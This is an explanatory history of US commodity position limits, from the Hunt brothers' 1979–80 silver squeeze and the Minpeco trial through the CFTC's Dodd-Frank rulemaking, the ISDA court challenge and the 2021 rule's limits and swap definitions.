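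The severity of the $500,000 fine depends on how much the family had earned. ABA Journal's *A tale of two silver markets* reports that the CFTC had sought profits of up to $100 million, but the figure should be treated with caution because the article also conflates the 1981 fine with the 1977 lawsuit. If the family made $100 million, the fine was half a percent of its profit, and even if it made only a tenth of that, the fine was 5 percent. By the time of the settlement, the brothers were already fighting the government over their much larger position in silver.

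## 1979 to 1989: the Hunt brothers' silver

When Nelson Bunker and William Herbert Hunt began their largest silver purchases in the summer of 1979, no speculative position limit applied to silver futures. A federal appeals court had ruled six months earlier that the family counted as one trader in soybeans, but the family could still hold as much silver as it could pay for. Congress had given the CFTC authority over silver in 1974, and the lawmakers who settled the final text wanted effective regulation from the day the law took effect, but Berkovitz recounts that neither the agency nor the exchanges capped positions in any metal. Walter Goldschmidt, chairman of the brokerage firm ContiCommodity, testified to senators that most people in the business had thought the silver market too big to need limits (Senate Committee on Agriculture, Nutrition, and Forestry, *Price Volatility in the Silver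 Futures Market*, 1980).

Silver sold for less than $10 an ounce before August 1979, passed $50 on January 17, 1980, and fell to $10.80 by March 27. By then the Hunts could no longer pay their brokers. Several of those brokers were also large stockbrokers, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated. Its staff report, *The Silver Crisis of 1980* (1982), records the family's holdings in detail but takes no position on whether anyone broke the law.

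### From futures to bullion

The brothers had bought silver since the early 1970s, when it cost about $2 an ounce and they thought it underpriced. From late 1976 they mostly rolled their futures forward, which means selling a contract before it comes due and buying one for a later month. This maintains the bet on the price without taking metal out of the warehouses.

In July 1979 the Hunts set up International Metals Investment Company (IMIC) in Bermuda with two Saudi partners. In August and September IMIC bought futures for about 50 million ounces, or 10,000 contracts of 5,000 ounces each. It later acquired about 57 million ounces of metal and still held futures for another 19 million. The two brothers and IMIC controlled about 123 million ounces in metal and futures at the end of July and 195 million at the start of January 1980. Roughly two thirds of the increase was metal.

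The Hunts obtained some of this metal by taking delivery on expiring contracts. They also used exchanges for physicals, private deals in which a long buys metal from a short and hands over futures contracts that cancel the short's position. Portland State University's *The Hunt Family Silver Venture*, a chronology drawn from Jeffrey Williams's book *Manipulation on Trial* (1995), lists two such deals from the autumn of 1979. The dealer Mocatta Metals agreed to exchange silver for 4,583 contracts, and another dealer, Sharps Pixley, agreed to deliver five million ounces to IMIC in exchange for 1,000 contracts.

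Futures required little money at first. At the end of 1979, a $30,000 deposit was enough to hold a contract for silver worth more than $170,000. When the price rose, the brokers paid each day's gain to the Hunts in cash. The brothers and IMIC held about 19,350 contracts on January 1, 1980, so every $1 rise in the price of an ounce brought in about $97 million. The SEC staff found about $1.4 billion of these payments on the brothers' balance sheets at the end of 1979. The family also owed $522 million in silver-related loans by mid-January. As long as the price kept rising, the Hunts could raise money for more silver without selling any.

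The Hunts spread their silver business over about 20 futures brokers. At the firms with the largest Hunt accounts, senior managers approved the positions because of the family's reputation for wealth. The stockbroking firms among them did not insist on knowing what the Hunts held elsewhere and did not ask one another about it. The SEC staff later counted 21 family members and related entities that held or traded silver, though Bunker Hunt, Herbert Hunt and IMIC had most of it.

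### Nine percent of the contracts, 122 percent of the silver

At the end of 1979, the Hunts and IMIC held about 20,000 silver contracts. These made up only 9 percent of the open interest in New York and Chicago, but the silver they covered equaled about 76 percent of the stock certified for delivery on the two exchanges. A market can support contracts for many times the silver in its warehouses only while holders of long positions are willing to sell their contracts back, and the Hunts were increasingly taking delivery of the metal instead.

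The CFTC's figures for the end of December include a second set of buyers, the Conti group, who traded mainly through ContiCommodity. According to Berkovitz, the Hunts and the Conti group together owned more than half of the deliverable silver in depositories licensed by COMEX, the New York exchange where most silver futures traded. They also held long positions in the March 1980 contract equal to 122 percent of all the silver in those depositories.

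Suppose the depositories held 100 million ounces. The two groups owned more than 50 million of them and had contracts to receive 122 million in March. Everyone else owned fewer than 50 million, so the shorts owed the two groups more than 2.4 ounces for each of those ounces.

The shorts could look for silver elsewhere. The dealer Handy & Harman estimated world stocks at 1.3 billion ounces. But an exchange accepts only silver of the right purity and form, and refining takes time. According to the Portland State University chronology, refining fees had risen from 10 cents an ounce to $4 by mid-January, which suggests that many owners were trying to convert their silver at once. The 122 percent also overstates the pressure if either group was prepared to sell its contracts before March.

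### A limit in Chicago and persuasion in New York

On October 25, 1979, the Chicago Board of Trade limited speculators to 600 silver contracts (three million ounces), whether in one delivery month or in all months combined. COMEX had no limit for another ten weeks, so a trader who had reached the limit in Chicago could still buy in New York.

COMEX tried persuasion. Its board set up a Special Silver Committee on October 3, and on October 22 the committee asked the Conti group to cut its December position by 500 contracts a week. The group agreed to move its positions into months after May 1980. On November 6 the committee interviewed Herbert Hunt, who denied working with the Conti group and said he had no physical silver and did not intend to take delivery. If the chronology reports this interview accurately, the claim about physical silver is hard to believe, because at the end of July the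 broker Bache was lending to the brothers and one of their companies against about 5.7 million ounces of bullion, by the SEC staff's count. On November 28, Bunker Hunt bought another 250 December contracts just before they came due for delivery.

On January 7, 1980, COMEX used emergency powers to impose its own limits of 500 contracts in the spot month or the month after it, and 2,000 contracts in all months combined. In a statement quoted by Berkovitz, the exchange complained that several buyers "apparently seek to use the futures market as a vehicle to acquire silver bullion". It added that positions of a "previously acceptable magnitude" had become unacceptable as the supply in its depositories shrank. A position that was harmless when the depositories were full could cause a squeeze once buyers had taken much of the metal.

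This measure, known as Silver Rule 7, was a position limit, although many popular accounts describe it as a restriction on buying with margin. Berkovitz dates COMEX limits of 500 and 2,000 contracts to January 7, and the financial website Safehaven, citing a book by Paul Sarnoff, lists the same limits as the terms of Silver Rule 7. According to Sarnoff, the rule also made any account with more than 100 contracts reportable and exempted bona fide hedgers. The Portland chronology likewise describes the rule as a limit of 500 contracts a month, and adds that margins had not risen between the autumn and mid-January. In a separate step on February 4, COMEX raised the margin on positions as large as the Hunts' from $30,000 to $60,000 a contract.

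A trader with enough cash can meet a higher margin requirement and keep every contract, but a position limit caps the number of contracts regardless of the trader's cash. The two measures are easy to confuse because both made it harder to keep a large position.

On January 21, COMEX restricted silver trading to liquidation, so traders could close positions but not open new ones, except to hedge. Chicago did the same the next day for the January, February and March contracts, and ordered traders to cut their February positions by a quarter in each of the next four weeks. Under such a rule, a long can sell only to hedgers and to shorts who are closing out their positions. The spot price fell by about $10 on January 22, to $34.

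On January 23, more than two weeks after announcing the limits, COMEX told the Hunts' brokers to aggregate the accounts of Bunker, Herbert, Lamar (their younger brother) and Douglas Hunt (Herbert's son) with IMIC's. With a limit of 2,000 contracts per trader, the five could have held 10,000 if counted separately. Aggregation restricted them to 2,000 in total, about a tenth of what Bunker, Herbert and IMIC had held across both exchanges at the start of the month.

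Some of the exchanges' limits applied to positions that traders already held. Goldschmidt supported limits in principle but told the Senate Committee on Agriculture, Nutrition, and Forestry that a retroactive limit is "tantamount to forced liquidation". He thought the exchanges should have acted in September. His firm had carried the Conti group's accounts and stood to suffer from forced sales, but his objection is sound because the CFTC's own case for limits rested partly on the danger of a large trader having to sell quickly. The House Agriculture Committee nevertheless wrote explicit authority into a later bill, the *Futures Trading Act of 1982*, for the CFTC to set emergency limits on positions traders already held.

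### Silver that the limits did not cover

The COMEX and Chicago limits capped futures positions, so the Hunts could reduce their futures without giving up any silver. Their largest deal of this kind was with Philipp Brothers, a metals dealer owned by Engelhard Minerals & Chemicals. The dealer had sold about 12,000 futures contracts short to hedge its stock of silver. Whenever the price rose, it had to pay cash on the futures, while the matching gain on its stock brought in no cash until it sold the metal. An executive told one of the company's banks that a further rise could require another $3 billion.

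Philipp Brothers therefore offered to sell some of its silver to the Hunts, the only buyers it thought had a large enough long position. Between January 11 and the end of the following week, the Hunts agreed to buy 28.5 million ounces at about $36 an ounce, $1.04 billion in all, in installments through July. They also transferred 5,698 long contracts to the dealer, canceling the same number of the dealer's short contracts.

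Within days of the COMEX limit, the Hunts replaced 5,698 futures contracts, covering 28.5 million ounces of silver, with a private agreement to buy the same amount at a fixed price over the next six months. Their total claim on silver did not change, and the exchange's limit did not apply to the agreement. The deal is weak evidence of evasion because the dealer proposed it to relieve its own shortage of cash, but it shows that a trader can comply with a futures limit and keep the same stake in the price.

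IMIC and members of the family also had forward positions, which are private agreements to buy at a later date, in London and Zurich. In March 1980, a representative seeking a loan for the Hunts told Barclays that they had begun to look to Europe as Chicago and COMEX tightened their rules. Barclays refused the loan, partly because it thought the London Metal Exchange might soon impose similar restrictions.

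Leaving bullion holdings uncapped can also weaken the futures limit. Suppose the limit is 500 contracts, or 2.5 million ounces, and depositories hold 50 million ounces available to buy. A trader at the limit has contracts covering 5 percent of that supply. If the trader then buys 40 million ounces of the bullion and refuses to sell, the same contracts cover a quarter of what remains available.

A limit on futures still makes such a campaign more expensive. A buyer of bullion has to pay the full price or persuade a bank to lend most of it. The Hunts had gained control of most of their new silver by first buying futures, which required only a small deposit. IMIC's 10,000 contracts from August and September were five times the number COMEX later allowed one trader.

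### The crash and the rescue

After its fall on January 22, silver settled between $31 and $38.50 for six weeks. The high price had drawn new supplies into the market and cut industrial demand. The Hunts took delivery on their expiring contracts instead of selling them, so they had to pay for the metal. Their silver-related debts rose from $522 million in mid-January to about $1.42 billion in late March. Several banks refused to lend more, and on March 14 the Federal Reserve discouraged loans for commodity speculation.

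The price began to fall again on March 10. IMIC missed a margin call of about $45 million at Merrill Lynch on March 13, and on March 17 the family could not meet a $44 million call at Bache in cash. Both firms accepted silver instead. On March 25 and 26, the Hunts stopped paying altogether, and on March 27 their brokers began to liquidate their positions.

A broker guarantees its customers' futures to the clearinghouse and must pay their losses if they don't. Bache carried about 4,500 Hunt contracts, and each day the price fell by the maximum of $1 an ounce cost it $22.5 million. At the end of February, its capital had been only about $38 million above the regulatory minimum. The SEC staff thought that the failure of even one such firm could have spread to clearinghouses, banks and other brokers. On March 26, after Bache asked for relief, COMEX cut silver margins by a third, which freed about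 $80 million for the firm.

COMEX limited the daily fall in most silver futures to $1 but set no such limit on the spot contract. On March 27, the later contracts averaged $13.26 above the spot price, and nobody would buy them at that level. Brokers still valued the Hunts' accounts at these official prices, so accounts that would have lost money in a sale appeared solvent.

The family owed Philipp Brothers $434 million on March 31. The Hunts settled by giving up the undelivered silver, another 8.5 million ounces that they had pledged as collateral, and a fifth of their interest in oil licenses in the Canadian Arctic. Thirteen banks then lent $1.1 billion to Placid Oil, which Hunt family trusts owned. Placid used the money to pay off the brothers' other silver debts, and by May 31 the crisis had passed.

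### Who was trading with whom

IMIC's ownership made it hard to assign to one trader. The two Saudi partners held half the votes, and a Delaware company owned by trusts for Bunker's and Herbert's children held the other half. The brothers' own IMIC shares carried no votes. But Herbert was a vice president of IMIC, Bunker was a director, and they and Lamar made up a majority of the Delaware company's board. Staff at Hunt Energy, where an employee had compiled the combined soybean reports, also kept the books on the family's silver.

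When IMIC ran out of money, Merrill Lynch looked to the Hunts to cover its debts. Merrill's managers said they had believed from the start that the Hunts would back the account, but they had nothing in writing. The Hunts' lawyers at first resisted a guarantee, but Bunker and Herbert signed one on April 1, 1980. According to the SEC report, Merrill could then count spare funds in Herbert's account toward IMIC's unpaid margin calls. The guarantee shows who was responsible for IMIC's debts that April, but it does not prove that the brothers had directed its trades, because a parent company or a relative may guarantee a loan without controlling the borrower's trading.

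Linking the Hunts to the Conti group was harder. The group's accounts included those of Naji Nahas, a Lebanese businessman living in Brazil; Banque Populaire Suisse; and Norton Waltuch, a broker at ContiCommodity. Goldschmidt told senators that Nahas and the bank traded through their own accounts and also owned shares in a fund managed by a ContiCommodity subsidiary. He said the fund had 30 or 40 other investors and held little silver. To determine what Nahas controlled, a regulator therefore had to separate the silver he directed from the silver in which he only had a share.

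In its report on the *Futures Trading Act of 1982*, the House Agriculture Committee gave its best estimate of the Conti group's peak futures position as 7,741 contracts, on November 30, 1979. The committee could not be more certain because foreign traders did not have to file one of the standard forms for new positions in metals. Traders who used foreign omnibus accounts, in which one firm combines many customers' trades under its own name, often avoided or ignored the reporting rules. The CFTC spent much of its effort trying to learn who owned these accounts and whether they had links to large American traders. The committee could not establish a connection between the Hunts and the Conti group.

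There was evidence that the Hunts and the Conti group acted together. IMIC and the Conti group both began buying in the summer of 1979, and both converted futures positions into physical silver. Nahas lent the Hunts $29.5 million between January 17 and March 27, 1980, according to the SEC staff's table of their loans. On March 26, Bunker Hunt announced a plan for bullion owners, including members of the Conti group, to issue bonds backed by silver.

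The loan and the bonds date from after the price had peaked, when everyone with a large stock of silver had a reason to keep the Hunts from selling theirs. This evidence shows that some of the buyers cooperated while the price was falling, but not that they had agreed to push it up. The simultaneous buying is more relevant to the earlier period, but people who expected inflation could have bought silver at the same time without speaking to each other.

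### Minpeco and the settlements

A jury heard Minpeco's case in 1988. Minpeco, a Peruvian state-owned mineral-marketing company, had sold silver futures short in October and November 1979 and lost heavily when the price jumped in December. Its complaint named the Hunts, IMIC, the Conti group, several brokers and both exchanges, according to the caption of *Minpeco, S.A. v. ContiCommodity Services, Inc* (U.S. District Court, S.D. New York, 1982). Some defendants settled before the trial. Nahas and IMIC's two Saudi partners had no property in the United States and did not contest the suit, according to the Deseret News' *3 Hunt guilty in plot to corner silver market*.

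After six months, the jury found that Bunker, Herbert and Lamar Hunt, IMIC and Mahmoud Fustok, the Saudi crown prince's brother-in-law, had conspired to manipulate the market. It awarded $63 million in damages. Antitrust law tripled this to $189 million, and earlier settlements reduced the total to $134 million, according to Time's *Big Bill for a Bullion Binge*. The $192 million figure in the Portland chronology appears to be the award before those deductions.

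The defendants asked the trial judge, Morris Lasker, to overturn the verdict, arguing in part that the jury should have considered each defendant's market share separately. In *Minpeco, S.A. v. Hunt*, Lasker kept to his instruction to the jury that "if joint action is charged and proven, it does permit aggregation". Without such proof, the jury could not combine the shares. Lasker was applying antitrust law, not the CFTC's rule for position limits, but the soybean case had depended on a similar question.

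The defendants also argued that Minpeco's analysis counted 48 trading accounts, of which 17 had no proven link to the conspiracy. Lasker partly agreed. The evidence against Dale and Gordon Huddleston, for example, showed only that they had bought and sold silver in parallel with the conspirators, and he ruled that parallel trading was not enough. In the soybean case, matching trades had counted against the Hunts, but the court also had evidence about the children's accounts, the loans and the combined reports. Lasker likewise found sufficient evidence that the defendants controlled the silver accounts of Bunker Hunt's children.

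The verdict survived because the 17 accounts were small. Their trades represented about 12 percent of the December 1979 COMEX stocks that the defendants were said to control, and 2 to 4 percent in each of two later contracts. Minpeco had to prove only that the conspiracy played a substantial part in causing the artificial price, not that every counted trade belonged to it. A regulator enforcing a position limit may have less room for error, because a few wrongly included accounts can determine whether a total exceeds the limit.

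The CFTC took longer than Minpeco to bring a case. The Los Angeles Times' *Hunt Brothers Accused of Manipulating Silver Futures in '79 and '80* reports that the agency had investigated since the crash of March 1980 but did not charge Bunker and Herbert Hunt and four associates with manipulation until 1985. It could not charge them with exceeding a position limit while they built the position, because no limit existed then.

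Bunker and Herbert filed for bankruptcy soon after the Minpeco judgment, and Lamar settled with the company. In December 1989 Bunker settled with the CFTC, accepting a ban from all commodity trading and a $10 million fine, then the largest in the agency's history. At the start of 1980, the brothers and IMIC had gained about that much on their futures when silver rose ten cents an ounce. The Los Angeles Times reported that the CFTC would collect the fine only after Bunker had paid his tax debts, which totaled many millions of dollars.

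### What moved the price

Minpeco's main evidence on the cause of the price rise came from Hendrik Houthakker, a Harvard economist. He testified that without manipulation, political and economic events would have raised the price of silver by only one or two dollars. It rose by more than $40. If his estimate was even roughly right, fear of inflation explains little of the rise. But Houthakker was the plaintiff's witness, and he defined the market narrowly. He counted only three futures contracts and the silver already in the warehouses, because he understood that other silver took weeks to process. The defendants offered testimony that it took very little time. Lasker did not decide who was right, since he had to determine only whether a reasonable jury could have believed Houthakker.

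Goldschmidt blamed the crises in Iran and Afghanistan and a general loss of faith in money. The Hunts, too, had first bought silver as protection against inflation. They could still have manipulated the market, because a family that buys silver out of fear for the dollar can end up with enough of it to dictate terms to the shorts.

Futures purchases alone do not easily explain the timing of the rise. Silver cost about $16 in both mid-September and late November, then more than doubled to $34.45 by the end of December. But the Hunt group's futures position fell from 24,722 contracts at the end of September, according to the House committee, to about 20,000 at the end of the year, according to the SEC staff. The Conti group's futures position also shrank in December, while both groups' stocks of metal were still growing. This pattern fits a squeeze on deliverable silver better than a price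 driven up by futures orders, though it does not rule out a rush into silver by other buyers, particularly after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in late December.

Herbert Hunt blamed the exchanges for the fall. In The New American (1986), he argued that high margins had kept small buyers out while the limits forced large traders to sell, which left him "a seller without buyers". The $10 drop on the day after COMEX stopped new purchases supports his argument. The rule is a less convincing explanation for the second fall. That fall began seven weeks later, after the price had held above $30 for a time, and by then the Hunts were running out of credit.

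The more serious charge was that exchange directors had changed the rules to save themselves. Reason's *Money* asked whether traders who wanted cheaper silver had manipulated the market. According to the report on the *Futures Trading Act of 1982*, most COMEX directors with large silver positions were net short in futures when the board imposed the position limits and the liquidation rule. But most of these positions were hedges. Counting metal and futures together, the directors as a group were net long for most of the period, so they didn't stand to make a speculative profit from lower prices.

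Directors with hedged silver could still have wanted prices to fall, because rising prices forced them to find cash. A dealer with ten million ounces of silver and 2,000 short contracts breaks even overall when the price rises by $10, but has to pay out $100 million in cash on the futures. At January 1980 interest rates of about 15 percent, borrowing that sum for a year cost $15 million. Philipp Brothers held a larger position of this kind. The House committee acknowledged that directors with hedged silver may have gained from the downturn in this way. It found no proof that they had acted for any reason other than to keep the market orderly, and it noted that the CFTC had been pressing them to take strong action. The CFTC reviewed the matter in 1982 and also found no evidence proving a conflict of interest.

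The missing proof matters less than it seems to, because the directors' financial interest and their duty called for the same action. Anyone trying to stop a squeeze would have capped the largest long positions, and so would a dealer who lacked cash. A limit set before the buying began would have avoided this problem, because nobody could have chosen it to suit the positions that he and his rivals already held. The CFTC proposed such a rule in 1980, arguing that limits on what a trader or group could control might have prevented the episode. In 1981 it required exchanges to set limits in every futures market that had none.

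## 1980 to 2021: how large the limits are and who is exempt

Rule 1.61, adopted in 1981, required exchanges to adopt speculative position limits but let them choose the size. According to Berkovitz, opponents asked whether the CFTC had shown that limits protect a market, whether limits could have prevented the price swings in silver, and why a crisis in one metal justified limits in markets with plentiful deliverable supplies. The CFTC replied that every market has a limited capacity to absorb large positions, and that Congress had already found limits desirable. Congress's view gave the agency authority to act, but it was not evidence about prices. The same dispute reached a court thirty years later.

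The rule told exchanges to base each limit on the positions that speculators customarily held. Such a limit restrains only unusually large traders and can rise as the market grows. In August 1984 COMEX tripled the silver limits it had imposed during the crisis, to 1,500 contracts in the spot month and 6,000 in all months combined.

For the spot month, CFTC staff applied a stricter test. Since 1981 they had required that the limit for every contract with physical delivery be no more than a quarter of the deliverable supply, according to the CFTC's *Revision of Federal Speculative Position Limits and Associated Rules* (1999). But a fixed limit can stop meeting this test if the supply shrinks. In corn and soybeans, the federal spot-month limit was 600 contracts, or three million bushels. In December 1996 the CFTC found that stocks eligible for delivery in Chicago had often dropped close to that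 amount or below it, so one speculator could have claimed every eligible bushel without exceeding the limit. The agency made the Chicago Board of Trade change its delivery terms but left the limit at 600 contracts.

### Accountability levels in place of limits

In January 1992 the CFTC let the Chicago Mercantile Exchange replace position limits with accountability levels in some currency and interest-rate futures. In June it offered the same choice for metals and energy contracts outside the spot month. It reasoned that these markets had grown so deep and liquid that they might not need a fixed cap. COMEX replaced its cap of 6,000 contracts for gold and silver with an accountability level of 7,500.

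COMEX's history is a reason for caution about accountability rules. In the autumn of 1979 it questioned Herbert Hunt and asked the Conti group to reduce its position, but it did not impose limits until January 1980. An accountability rule gives an exchange more power than COMEX had then, because traders agree in advance to stop adding contracts if the exchange orders them to, but the exchange still has to decide to give the order.

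The 1999 rule made accountability a standard option. An exchange could use it for a metal or energy contract outside the spot month once the contract had traded for a year, with an average open interest of 50,000 contracts, a daily volume of 5,000 and a liquid cash market. Silver would probably have passed the open-interest test in 1979. The Hunts and IMIC then held about 20,000 contracts, or 9 percent of the open interest in New York and Chicago, which implies a total of more than 200,000. The size tests do not detect a shortage of deliverable metal, so the separate spot-month limit matters more when there is one.

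The New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX) argued that exchanges should have sole responsibility for position limits because they knew their markets best. It also doubted that a quarter of deliverable supply was the right ceiling for every commodity. The CFTC answered that every physical-delivery contract approved since 1981 had met this standard.

### Larger limits for farm commodities

The CFTC continued to set the limits on the main farm commodities itself. In 1992 it proposed raising them using a formula based on open interest. Fund managers and brokers strongly supported the proposal, but most farm producers and their organizations opposed any increase. The agency adopted half of the increase in 1993 and the rest in 1999.

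Before the second step, CFTC staff studied the first and found that it had only a modest effect on large traders' positions. They thought any changes in how the markets performed probably had other causes. The CFTC took these findings as a sign that higher limits were safe. They could equally mean that the old limits had restrained few traders, in which case the study offers little evidence about what happens when many traders increase their positions.

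Under the 1999 rule, the all-months limit on soybeans had risen to 5,500 contracts, or 27.5 million bushels. One speculator could therefore hold more than the combined 23.7 million bushels over which the CFTC had sued eight members of the Hunt family in 1977. The spot-month limit, however, was still 600 contracts, the same limit that had applied to the Hunts.

Congress loosened the rules for exchanges again in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000. Exchanges had to adopt position limits or accountability levels only "where necessary and appropriate". CFTC guidance from 2001 added that limits were generally unnecessary where the threat of manipulation or excessive speculation was very low. The new standard replaced the principle behind Rule 1.61, that every market needs a cap unless the CFTC grants an exemption.

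### Dodd-Frank and the 2011 rule

Congress changed direction in July 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, its response to the financial crisis. The Act ordered the CFTC to set limits "as appropriate" on futures in physical commodities, within 180 days for metals and energy and 270 days for farm goods. It also extended the limits to commodity swaps, in which two parties exchange payments that depend on a commodity's price without transferring the commodity. Without this extension, a trader at the futures limit could use swaps to increase their exposure to the same price.

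In October 2011 the CFTC adopted limits for 28 commodities, in the spot month and outside it. The CFTC's *Position Limits for Futures and Swaps* (2011) reports 15,116 comments on the proposal. Most supported it, and more than 6,000 urged the agency to act quickly. Only about 100 letters discussed the proposal in detail, and about 55 asked the CFTC to withdraw or significantly change it. The comment count is good evidence that the public supported the rule, but not that the rule had merit.

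Supporters, including two associations of fuel sellers, argued that limits are meant to prevent harm, so the CFTC should not have to measure excessive speculation before acting. Delta Air Lines, a large buyer of fuel, suggested that the agency start with working assumptions and refine the limits as it collected better data. Michael Greenberger, a law professor at the University of Maryland, noted that Congress had ordered the CFTC to study the effects of the limits within a year after imposing them, and argued that it would hardly have done so if it had wanted the proof first.

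CME Group, which owns the largest US futures exchanges, argued that the statute required the CFTC first to find that limits were necessary and then to choose appropriate ones. Asset managers, banks and energy companies also complained that the agency had not shown a need for the limits.

Three of the five commissioners voted for the rule. One of them, Michael Dunn, called position limits "a sideshow" and said nobody had given the agency reliable economic analysis showing that excessive speculation was affecting the markets it regulated or that limits would prevent it. He voted yes because he thought Congress had left no choice: "The law is clear, and I will follow the law." Jill Sommers, who voted no, warned that the rule would hurt hedgers most and might raise food and energy costs. The other dissenter, Scott O'Malia, argued that the agency could decide to set no limits where they were not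 appropriate.

### ISDA v. CFTC

Two trade associations sued before the rule took effect. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA) represents firms in the swaps business, and the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association represents securities firms, banks and asset managers. In September 2012 Judge Robert Wilkins of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for them (*Memorandum Opinion*, 2012).

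The case depended on the wording of the sentence that had authorized limits since 1936, which allowed those that the agency "finds are necessary" to prevent the burden of excessive speculation. Wilkins held that this clearly requires a finding. The agency and its predecessor had made such findings for 45 years, beginning with the 1938 grain order's finding that speculative positions above two million bushels tended to cause unreasonable price changes. This is consistent with Berkovitz's observation that the old commission never found actual harm, since it found only that limits were necessary to prevent harm.

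Dodd-Frank added a new instruction to set limits "in accordance with the standards set forth" in the older paragraph. The associations thought these standards included a requirement to make a finding, but the CFTC thought they covered only the rules for adding positions together. The parties also disagreed about the phrase "as appropriate". The CFTC took it to mean that the agency must set limits at suitable levels, while the associations took it to mean that the agency must set limits only if they were suitable.

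Nineteen senators and a group of House Democrats told the court that Congress had intended to make limits compulsory. The statute's deadlines also supported the CFTC's position, since Congress had referred to "the limits required" within 180 or 270 days. But the associations pointed out that if Congress had required limits without any finding, it had required them for all physical commodities, yet the CFTC had chosen 28.

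Wilkins found both readings plausible. Courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, but only if the agency had recognized the ambiguity and used its own judgment. The CFTC had insisted throughout that the law was clear, so Wilkins struck down the rule and sent the matter back to the agency. He did not decide whether limits work, or whether the CFTC could choose to impose them without a finding if it gave its reasons.

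The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy (IATP), which supports tight limits, complained that judges usually defer to agencies on ambiguous laws and that Wilkins had sided with the industry's reading. The first complaint overlooks the condition on that deference. The second is only partly right, because Wilkins accepted the industry's reading of the 1936 sentence but not its reading of the Dodd-Frank order.

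Although the ruling was narrow, it removed the new limits on energy and metals. It left in place the part of the 2011 rule that raised the existing limits on farm commodities, so a law that Congress had passed to restrain speculation had so far only allowed larger speculative positions in grain.

The associations had also conceded that the CFTC could set limits before any harm occurred, as long as it first determined that excessive speculation was reasonably likely and that limits would probably curb it at an acceptable cost. The dispute was therefore about how much evidence the agency needed to act in advance.

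The CFTC (2013) appealed, with support from senators led by Carl Levin and from the Commodity Markets Oversight Coalition. In November 2013 it voted 3–1 to propose new limits on 28 commodities, according to Energy Risk's *CFTC proposes 'unassailable' position limits rule*. The Futures Industry Association urged the agency to withdraw the re-proposed limits, according to GlobalCapital's *FIA urges CFTC to withdraw derivative position limit proposals*. The CFTC issued two more proposals in 2016, then withdrew all three and restarted the rulemaking in 2020.

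### The contracts and limits in the 2021 rule

The CFTC published its final rule in January 2021, after receiving about 75 comment letters. It now accepted that it had to find limits necessary before setting them, as the associations had argued in 2012. It made this finding for 25 contracts, all with physical delivery. Its two connected reasons were that these futures are important to the trade in the underlying commodities and that the commodities are particularly important to the national economy. Both reasons concern how much damage excessive speculation would do, not how likely such speculation is.

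Nine of the 25 contracts already had federal limits. They are corn, oats, soybeans, soybean meal, soybean oil, cotton and three kinds of wheat. The rule added seven farm contracts (live cattle, rice, cocoa, coffee, orange juice and two kinds of sugar), five metals (gold, silver, copper, platinum and palladium) and four energy contracts (crude oil, natural gas, gasoline and heating oil). These limits, in numbers of contracts, show the range:

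| Commodity | Spot-month limit | Federal limit outside the spot month |
|---|---|---|
| Corn | 1,200 | 57,800 |
| Soybeans | 1,200 | 27,300 |
| Wheat (Chicago) | 1,200 | 19,300 |
| Cotton | 900 | 11,900 (5,950 in one month) |
| Oats | 600 | 2,000 |
| Gold | 6,000 | None |
| Silver | 3,000 | None |
| Palladium | 50 | None |
| Crude oil | 6,000, falling to 4,000 | None |
| Natural gas | 2,000 | None |

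The exchange estimates the deliverable supply, and the CFTC checks the estimate. Each spot-month limit may be at most a quarter of that supply. The limits therefore vary with the amount of metal or grain available, not with the value of the market. NYMEX's own spot-month limit for palladium was 650 contracts in 2010, thirteen times the 2021 federal limit. In crude oil, the limit drops from 6,000 contracts to 5,000 and then 4,000 over the last three days before the final trading day.

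A trader can hold up to the spot-month limit in each of two kinds of contract, physically delivered and cash-settled, but can't offset one position against the other. Suppose a trader were long 3,000 physically delivered corn contracts and short 1,800 cash-settled ones. If the positions could be offset, the trader would be long 1,200 contracts and within the limit, but could still demand delivery of 15 million bushels from the shorts. Because the positions are counted separately, the 3,000 contracts violate the limit.

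Most of the limits apply to a trader's combined positions on all exchanges and in equivalent swaps. So for most of the 25 commodities, a trader at the limit can no longer keep buying on another exchange, as silver traders could in 1979.

The CFTC's biggest change from the 2011 rule was to drop federal limits outside the spot month for the 16 newly covered contracts. It wanted to allow for differences between commodities, and it thought exchanges understood their own markets and could act faster. Whether spot-month limits are enough depends on their purpose. They directly address corners, which require a large position near delivery. But the government's 1926 reports blamed swings in wheat prices on large traders in any month, whether or not they meant to squeeze anyone. The same argument would apply to crude oil unless there is a reason to treat it differently from wheat.

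In 1979 IMIC bought 10,000 silver contracts over two months. A speculator who did the same today in distant delivery months would break no federal limit, although COMEX could step in. As delivery approached, the federal rule would require the trader to reduce the position in the expiring contract to 3,000.

### The open-interest formula

Outside the spot month, the CFTC generally set the nine farm limits at 10 percent of open interest for the first 50,000 contracts and 2.5 percent of everything above that. In a market with an open interest of 400,000 contracts, the first 50,000 add 5,000 to the limit and the other 350,000 add 8,750. The limit is 13,750 contracts, or about 3.4 percent of open interest.

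The 1999 and 2011 rules applied the 10 percent rate only to the first 25,000 contracts of open interest and 2.5 percent to the rest, which gives a limit of 11,875 contracts for a market with an open interest of 400,000. The new formula applies the 10 percent rate to the first 50,000 contracts. This adds 1,875 contracts to the limit in every market with an open interest of at least 50,000, a big increase for a small market but a trivial one for corn. The corn limit grew from 9,000 contracts in 1999 to 57,800, mostly because open interest grew.

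The lower rate on large markets reduces the share that one trader can hold. At an open interest of 50,000, ten traders at the limit could hold every long contract. Corn's limit of 57,800 corresponds to an open interest of about 2.16 million, where it would take 38 traders.

A corn speculator can now hold 289 million bushels outside the spot month, almost 145 times the two million allowed in 1938. But the limit has fallen as a share of the market, from about 3.6 percent of Chicago's average open interest in the years before the 1938 order to about 2.7 percent of the open interest implied by the formula.

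The industry's main concern is that limits will restrict a growing market, and tying the limit to open interest prevents this. However, open interest includes speculators' own contracts, so if speculators bring more money into a market, open interest rises and each of them may hold more the next time the CFTC applies the formula. Farm producers who worry about speculation itself have reason to dislike a cap that grows with it. The spot-month limit doesn't have this problem because it depends on the physical supply.

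### Which swaps count

A swap counts toward the limit if its material terms are identical to those of a covered futures contract. The two may differ in size and in whether a clearing organization stands between the parties, and their delivery dates may differ by less than one calendar day (less than two for natural gas). The definition excludes contracts on commodity indexes and contracts based on average prices over a month.

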